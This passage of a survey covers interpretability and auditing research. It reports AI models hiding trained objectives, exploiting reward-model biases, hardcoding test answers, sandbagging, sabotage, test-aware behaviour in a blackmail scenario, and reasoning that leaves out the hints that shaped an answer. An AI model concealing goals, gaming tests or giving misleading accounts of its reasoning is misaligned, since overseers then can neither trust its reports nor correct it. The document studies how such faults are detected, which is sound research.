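A replacement model might also reach the right output through different steps from the original. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in both models and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about a long chain of them.

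Even a correctly traced feature can have the wrong label. The researchers studied addition because they could run every two-digit sum and see exactly when each feature was active. They had mislabelled some features when they relied only on examples of text. For instance, they thought one feature represented a sum ending in 5, but it responded to a pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9. They expect labels to be much less reliable for subjects such as refusals, where they cannot check every case.

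Because of these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem would be only very modest evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that tracing would detect it one time in four and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 7.7% (0.075/(0.075 + 0.9)).

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders draw these graphs for popular models whose parameters anyone can download. Claude's parameters are private, so outsiders cannot use the software to repeat the Haiku experiments.

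### Natural language autoencoders

A circuit graph takes training and patience to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that produces ordinary text instead. The method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, writes a few short paragraphs describing a single activation, h. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of h from that description alone. If the estimate is close to h, the description must have contained much of the information in h.

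The researchers train the verbaliser and the reconstructor to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one, ĥ. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when ĥ is closer to h. Before this stage, the researchers train both on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the verbaliser writes nonsense.

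They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

Here m is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders that the researchers trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions missed between a fifth and two-fifths of the variation in the activations.

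Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the method helped it investigate why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian at points in the prompt before the word "vodka", the most obvious hint. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

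Inspecting the model's internal state led the researchers to suspect that the behaviour came from faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. They then found such examples in the training data. Finding them makes the explanation credible, though retraining the model without them would be a stronger test.

The researchers also used the descriptions to try to change what the model wrote. They returned to the couplet about the carrot, this time with Opus 4.6, and edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions of the description into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

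Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the intervention might simply have made that word more likely everywhere. An experiment on rewards avoids this objection. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and applied the change at a single token, odd answers became much more common.

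This suggests that the description had captured something about the reward that affected the model's choice. But the behaviour changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the model's public API.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not put into words. They collected transcripts from real use and from 16 evaluations, seven about alignment and nine about capabilities. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if another model judged that at least one of these descriptions showed recognition of a test.

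By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it might be in a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark.

The rates were lower in real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming assistant, both about designing evaluations. The rate was also low, but not zero, in conversations with users of Claude's website and programming service.

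The exact percentages depend heavily on the rule for counting transcripts. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag among 50 descriptions would be 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. The sampling can also miss awareness. In one test, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 said openly that this was a test more often than the measure detected awareness, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens often missed the short passage where it said so. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare conditions and do not claim that a rate of 20% means the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

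Such comparisons give the best support for the measure. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations tested when the researchers pushed the activations towards a pattern associated with testing, and fell when they pushed the other way. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. These results would be hard to explain if the descriptions were unrelated to what Opus 4.6 represented, but they do not confirm any single description.

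### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The reconstruction score does not depend on whether the description is true. In principle, the verbaliser and the reconstructor could develop a code that people cannot read. In some early runs without the summary stage, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished autoencoders for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

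False details are a more common problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser identified the subject correctly but named a particular source that the text did not mention. Such an error may do little harm to the reconstruction, and could even improve it if it brings ĥ closer to the activations that texts about Korean history usually produce. Deleting false claims related to the subject worsened the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, while the reconstructions improved.

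The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so its description may include inferences that the model under study did not make. For example, if an activation represents only a chemistry question with four possible answers, the verbaliser could infer that the question comes from an exam. This matters most for evaluation awareness, where nobody can check the description against a known answer.

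The researchers trust the general themes of the descriptions more than the details, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They also compare the descriptions with evidence from other methods. In one example, they asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question.

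Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. The descriptions also cover only what an activation contains at one point, not how the model computed it.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. They described it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from neuroscience, where it refers to information that many parts of the brain can use at once.

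It starts with the residual stream h at layer l and token position t. A small change to h passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's state at that position and later ones. The derivative of the final state with respect to h records how much each number in the final state moves when each number in h changes slightly. The lens is the average of these derivatives:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

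The researchers average the derivative over 1,000 prompts, all starting positions t, and all positions t′ at or after t. This gives one matrix, or square table of numbers, for each layer. Averaging isolates a concept's general effect on the model's words, which the derivative for a single prompt would mix with the particular use the model makes of the concept in that prompt.

To read an activation h from layer l, the researchers compute:

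softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

Multiplying h by J_l estimates its effect on the final layer. The function norm rescales the result, as the model does before producing an output. W_U is the model's unembedding matrix, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest values are the readout. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_l. It works fairly well near the end of the model but less well in earlier layers.

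One of the prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The correct answer is 8, and the word "spider" appeared in the readout at intermediate layers although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction in the activations, and the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained. When they swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed to 6.

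The researchers repeated this kind of swap on 50 factual prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. The "ant" direction might have worked only because it already contained some trace of "6". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

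### What the lens misses

The lens can read only a small part of an activation. A combination of about 25 token directions accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a model's activations, beyond what random directions would explain. But this part can have a disproportionate effect. In an experiment on 90 prompts, the researchers found the full pattern representing an intermediate concept and split it into a part the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part held roughly 10–15% of the pattern's variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the readable part.

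This result is also relevant to natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder that reconstructs 70% of the variation in an activation may not capture 70% of what matters for behaviour, because a small part of the activation may determine the answer.

The lens works less well on some concepts and tasks. In a test of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, the model gave the intended answer in 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps between countries worked best, and swaps between number words worked poorly. The model may handle small numbers in a part of its activations that the lens cannot read, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the tokens for those numbers.

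Some behaviour seems to bypass the readable part. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have represented the language in some other way.

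In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how many characters a line contained. A model may therefore be using a concept even when the concept does not appear in the readout.

The blackmail test shows how the lens can help explain a reassuring result. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, and in 71% of them it said in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". After that, the model explicitly mentioned a test in only 3% of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 trials, or 7%. It had apparently behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

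The model still declined in the large majority of the altered trials, often on ethical grounds. The 7% figure is a poor forecast of behaviour in real use, because the researchers had altered the model's activations and the scenario was still artificial. Removing these directions may also have impaired the model's ability to detect when something is false, which is useful outside tests too.

The paper lists several limits. In its basic form, the lens assigns directions only to single tokens, so it has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the readout is noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Those layers may contain no concepts ready for the model to put into words, or the lens may fail to detect them. The lens captures even the later layers only approximately and incompletely.

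The researchers do not claim that all strategic or misaligned reasoning passes through the part of the activations the lens can read. They suggest that sufficiently practised bad behaviour might bypass it, much as the model continued in Spanish after they replaced "Spanish" with "French".

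## Blind tests of whether internal explanations help

In the experiments on Claude's activations, the researchers usually chose which behaviour to study and had some idea of what a sensible explanation would be. This can make it easy to accept a false one. A better test is whether people learn something new from an explanation.

Researchers can set up a blind test by training a model to have a particular fault, keeping the fault secret from investigators, and seeing whether the investigators find it. They can also check whether an explanation of a model's behaviour on some inputs predicts its behaviour on new ones.

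### A game with a hidden objective

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the results of an auditing game, a blind test in which teams try to find out what is wrong with a model. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe its training. It first learned from documents about an invented University of Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The supposed finding was that all reward models share 52 preferences, ranging from harmless ones, such as including chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as not telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

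The resulting habits looked unrelated, but they had one cause. The model did whatever it had learned that reward models score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Blind investigators can therefore uncover something that a model conceals, but the result does not show that these teams succeeded because they read activations. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that had helped auditors win this auditing game did so by letting them trace the odd behaviour back to the training data. Outside auditors may not have that data. Even a developer who has it may find little there if the harmful examples are very rare, or if no particular examples caused the fault.

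A later experiment with AI agents as the investigators made this dependence clearer. The agents could win the game with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the invented study, but they failed when the autoencoder's training data excluded those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating data.

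People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start fresh each time, so researchers can use them to compare many tools. One agent in Anthropic's July 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

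### AuditBench

AuditBench extends the game to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, built these from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

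The researchers trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 documents that described it. Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them again not to reveal it. The milder of two methods used example answers that hid the behaviour, and the stricter method also penalised answers that revealed it.

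The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tools did not use the model's activations. One gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another had the model write the user's next message, and a third forced it to begin its reply with particular words. These methods can reveal information that a model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant.

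None of the three methods helped when the agent had to come up with its own inputs. They helped a great deal when a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent received all the results. The success rate then rose to 58.0% with text continuation, 53.2% with user messages and 51.6% with forced openings.

The five tools that used activations did less well. On models with the milder secrecy training, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned its behaviour from documents, but made almost no difference when it had learned from conversations. On models with the stricter training, they lowered the agent's average success by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. A tool that pushed the activations towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

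The 58.0% figure also depends on how the researchers trained the models. Text continuation succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, perhaps because it resembles how they learned the behaviour. Average success across all the tools was only 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter secrecy training. The best tool beat plain chat by just 2.1 points on these models. Developers do not know which kind of test model a real fault would most resemble, so a tool that works only on the easy ones could falsely reassure them.

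### Why good evidence did not always help

A tool can turn up the right clue without helping the agent reach the correct answer, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They found that some tools did well when they assessed the output directly, but did not improve the agent's investigations.

One of the models, for instance, cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the answers to specific test cases and presenting it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and did not check for cheating.

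A clue is much easier to recognise when you already know the answer. The agent made similar mistakes with evidence from conversations. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of earlier conversations described exactly this behaviour, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

Some tools also misled the agent. When the honesty tool altered a model's activations, the model often claimed to have faults it did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. The agent left other tools unused, such as simple text continuation, which it never tried in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

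Activations clearly helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. In one set of 16 runs, the agent found this once with chat alone, eight times with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 times with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But it also found this 15 times when it used forced openings or text continuation with help from the second AI model, so the activations were useful but not essential.

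The design of the tools may have disadvantaged the methods that use activations. The agent could follow up a suspicion by giving the second AI model a hint. But the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle gave it only a fixed report on 50 general prompts, so it could not inspect the activations behind a suspicious reply. Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

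The choice of test models in AuditBench may instead have favoured interpretability, though conversation with the models still worked better. Training a model on a narrow set of examples leaves traces in its activations that are fairly easy to read, while a fault that developed more gradually might not.

All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so AuditBench cannot measure how often an audit would wrongly find fault with a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that included harmless models. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

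Auditors can also miss things when they rely on conversation with a model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, where access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### Natural language autoencoders in the original game

Interpretability did better when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden objective. They tested whether natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary text, could help an agent find the objective without the training data. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the original game. To succeed, its report had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models, so listing the habits was not enough.

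Anthropic reports that agents with natural language autoencoders won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents without them won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the activations across the reply. Some descriptions identified the habit as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

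This is a real improvement, though the agent still failed in at least 85% of runs. It also had help that someone auditing an unfamiliar model would lack. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Explanations from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Someone who did not know what to look for could easily have picked the wrong layer.

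It is also unclear how much of the information came from the activations. The autoencoder's own training text did not include the invented study, but the autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had learned about the study. The part that writes the descriptions might therefore have supplied some of the information itself. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the objective, but it does matter to anyone who treats a description as an account of what the model computed at that point.

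The training data remained a powerful source of evidence. Some agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the documents about the study. They often found these documents almost at once, and the autoencoder gave them no further advantage. Agents that could search all the training data did worse. They tended to assume that the fault came from a later stage and looked there first.

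### How the two tests compare

The result for natural language autoencoders may seem to contradict AuditBench, but the tests differ in several ways.

| | AuditBench | Test of natural language autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Models under investigation | 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B | One version of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Investigator | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| What counts as success | One of ten guesses describes the hidden behaviour | The report identifies the cause behind many behaviours |
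| Baseline success | 35.5% with chat alone | Under 3% without these autoencoders or training data |
| Best result | 58.0% with text continuation and a second AI model | 12–15% with these autoencoders and no training data |

The percentages are not comparable because investigators in AuditBench have to identify what a model does, while those in the other test have to explain why it does it. Investigators can often discover a behaviour by getting the model to produce it, but even a thousand recipes with chocolate in them would not reveal the cause. The natural language autoencoders mainly helped the agents connect a habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

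The two results are therefore compatible. Conversation may be the better way to discover a behaviour, while activations can help explain it. The evidence that activations help comes from a single model, in which the researchers had deliberately planted a cause simple enough to state in a sentence. Faults that arise by accident may not have such simple explanations. Anthropic calls the game "a toy model of misalignment" and interprets the results cautiously.

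AuditBench did not test natural language autoencoders. The closest method it tested was the activation oracle, one of the two most effective tools that used activations.

### Checking descriptions against known facts

An auditing game can show that descriptions of activations help an investigator without showing that any particular description is true. To check whether a description is true, researchers would need to know what the activation represents, and usually they don't. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses this difficulty. The summaries that Claude writes to start an autoencoder's training are guesses. If the text is about greyhounds, a reasonable guess is that the activation represents dogs. The post calls such a guess "plausible" instead of "true", and does not call an absurd guess false, because nobody knows whether either matches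 the model's computation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method in five settings where they could work out in advance what information an activation should contain. The descriptions became more informative as training went on, though some gains were small. On a classification test, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

These tests show that the descriptions contain real information, but the researchers acknowledge that a language model that read the whole prompt would probably have scored well on all five. Their study of false details has a similar limit. They could check a description's claims about the text of a prompt but not its claims about the model's reasoning, and only claims about reasoning would tell a developer something that is not already in the prompt. The auditing game comes closer to testing those claims, because the researchers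 had implanted the objective themselves and knew what a correct explanation had to include.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation should also help to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tried yet. Test scores alone do not show whether a model is more like a student who understands a method, and can still solve a problem when the numbers change, or one who has only memorised the answer.

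*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to test whether a model's internals reveal how reliably it can solve a problem. Each entry receives a mathematical olympiad problem and a model that has solved it, and must predict whether the model will still be right on most altered versions of the problem. For example, one geometry problem gives the lengths of a triangle's three sides, and the organisers can change the lengths and calculate the new answer automatically. They can therefore produce as many variants as they need, and they keep the test problems private.

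Guessing would be right half the time. The organisers tried two simple methods on an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, was right about 58% of the time, give or take 7.5 points. It used the activations at the last token of the problem, before the model began to answer. A method based on the model's confidence during its chain of thought was right about 69% of the time, give or take 10 points.

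A model's internals seem to contain some information about whether its success will last, but these methods extract only a little of it. They were baselines for the entrants to beat, so they do not show the limit of what interpretability can do. The better method also does not explain the model's reasoning. A low confidence score can indicate that an answer is fragile, but it does not identify the step that will fail.

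In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, as a web agent, which carries out tasks by clicking and typing on websites. At each step the agent received a list of possible actions and had to choose one. It tried to do something not on the list in 32.6% of 2,071 actions. For example, when asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's website, it tried to type in a search box that was not among its options.

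A probe could often predict these errors before the agent had written any tokens, with an AUROC of 0.80 (guessing would score 0.5). When the researchers shifted the activations along a direction that a probe had learned, they corrected up to 85% of the invalid actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held for all the actions in the study, the error rate would fall from about 33% to about 10%.

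That would be useful, but it did not explain the errors. The researchers tried to trace them to particular parts of the model, but the best adjustment they found corrected only 8.9% of them. When they amplified a single layer, the agent sometimes produced gibberish, whereas its natural errors were sensible requests for buttons that did not exist. A sparse autoencoder did not help either, because the features that best separated errors from valid actions seemed unrelated to the problem.

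The list of actions clearly affected the agent's choices, but the researchers could not identify which property of the list caused an error. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element, so it could recover its choice from its history even after the researchers scrambled the list. An explanation based on one step might therefore fail on the next.

The successful probe had a similar weakness. When the researchers changed the list from JSON, a standard data format, to a numbered list without changing the available actions, the probe's predictions became much worse and the correction lost much of its effect. The probe had apparently learned something about the original format along with whatever distinguishes a valid action from an invalid one. A developer who tested it only on the original format would not have discovered this.

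### Useful tools or complete explanations

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, where researchers judge a method by whether it helps with a measurable safety task, from ambitious interpretability, where they aim to explain a model's mechanisms completely.

AuditBench supports the demand for practical tests. Sparse autoencoders can produce features that people recognise, but they hardly helped the agent find hidden behaviours. Without a comparison against ordinary conversation, someone could easily have assumed that those readable features improved the audit. Aghzal and colleagues cite other researchers' related criticism that few findings about models' mechanisms have led to concrete improvements in performance.

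The web agent shows why practical success may not be enough. The correction worked well until the format changed, and the researchers did not understand the mechanism well enough to predict when it would fail. A fuller explanation might have let them do so, but their attempts to find one made much less progress than they had made with the probe, and a developer with a product to release cannot wait indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to use such tools where tests show that they work, and to test them again whenever conditions change.

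Researchers could also make the tests more demanding. In a survey of whether understanding how models work makes them safer, Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability to produce claims that others can reproduce and could prove false, and they propose a common framework for evaluating those claims. They see interpretability as a possible route to better prediction and control, but write that it is not clear whether today's approaches are "suitable and sufficient" for serious failures that behavioural tests handle poorly. They treat interpretability as one method among many and warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence.

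## What models say about their own behaviour

The easiest way to find out why a model did something is to ask it. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2025 while tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. When they asked it for 36 + 59, it correctly answered 95. Its activations contained two parallel calculations. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they produced 95.

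The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but it did not match what the researchers had found in the activations.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training favoured calculations that helped Haiku get sums right. Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating the explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying digits.

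Haiku gave this explanation after its answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, but it can still be misleading. In another problem, Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot compute that cosine directly. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, Haiku worked backwards internally, dividing 4 by 5, but its written steps started with a cosine of 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. On a similar problem with an easy square root, Haiku calculated properly and got the same result whatever the user suggested.

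### The hint experiment

Tracing a circuit takes hours, so researchers use a cheaper test to check written reasoning on thousands of questions. They ask a model a question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint. They ignore cases where the answer stays the same, because there the hint had no visible effect. The result is:

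faithfulness rate = (switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

In an influential 2025 study, Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

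Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in each case depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Model | Developer | Rate judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate from word search and panel |
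|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | AI2 | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | StepFun | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | Baidu | 62.8% | 75.1% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | NVIDIA | 60.9% | 67.4% |
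| OLMo-3-7B-Think | AI2 | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance | 39.7% | 37.1% |

These rates are mostly much higher than the earlier ones, but they are not good evidence that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 39% in the earlier study to 74.8% in the new one. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the developer may have updated the model.

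The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends heavily on the judge. For hints about the professor's opinion, the word search and panel gave an average rate of 97.3%, while Claude gave 53.9%. A model can mention the professor but present its own argument as the reason for its answer. Whether that counts as an acknowledgement depends on how strict the judge is.

Models acknowledged a hint least often (35.5% of the time) when it claimed that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, and most often (79.4%) when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is mildly reassuring for a developer who mainly wants to catch rule-breaking, but less so for one who wants to know whether a model is just agreeing with the user.

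Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and OLMo, differed in faithfulness by almost 25 percentage points.

Most users read only the final answer, which is much less informative than the reasoning. In a rough word count, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young describes this as suppression, but a simpler explanation may be that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask them to explain the choice.

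A model may also switch answers for a reason unrelated to the hint, and the test would then wrongly mark its explanation as incomplete for not mentioning the hint. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, reduces this problem by counting only cases where the model was right without the hint and then switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model is less likely to give the hinted answer by chance when it has no list of options.

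### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation involves a huge number of operations, and a few paragraphs of text must omit most of them. The text could leave out the hint and still be accurate about what it includes.

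They first ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original one. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many of their set-ups, and 60% of the time in one.

Another experiment separated two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. The hint can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To measure the second effect, Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that never mentioned it. They gave this reasoning back to the model with the original question and no hint. They calculated:

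indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question without the hint, c is the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and c_h is the reasoning it wrote with the hint. For the professor hint, the effect was clearly different from zero in all three models, so the models did not simply make up their reasoning after settling on an answer.

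This is a good reply to the claim that chains of thought don't affect a model's answers, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to know why the model gave its answer. Suppose a manager privately tells an employee which supplier to choose, and the employee writes a report with real arguments for that supplier. The report may persuade the board without revealing the manager's instruction.

Zaman and Srivastava also found that models often mention a hint if they get more attempts. With the professor hint, Google's small Gemma model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. But a model that mentioned a hint only 13% of the time would also have about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87^16), and a user normally sees only one attempt.

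Zaman and Srivastava reply that hints hidden in metadata or visual marks showed almost no such rise, which suggests a real difference between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning. The same pattern would appear if models had almost no chance of mentioning those hints on any attempt. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the measure cannot show whether an individual answer is incomplete or unfaithful, and they claim only that failing to mention a hint does not prove unfaithfulness.

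### Whether models can observe their own states

Even a model that tries to report its reasons accurately can succeed only if it has some access to its own activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested Anthropic's models for this access by inserting a known concept into their activations and asking whether they detected it.

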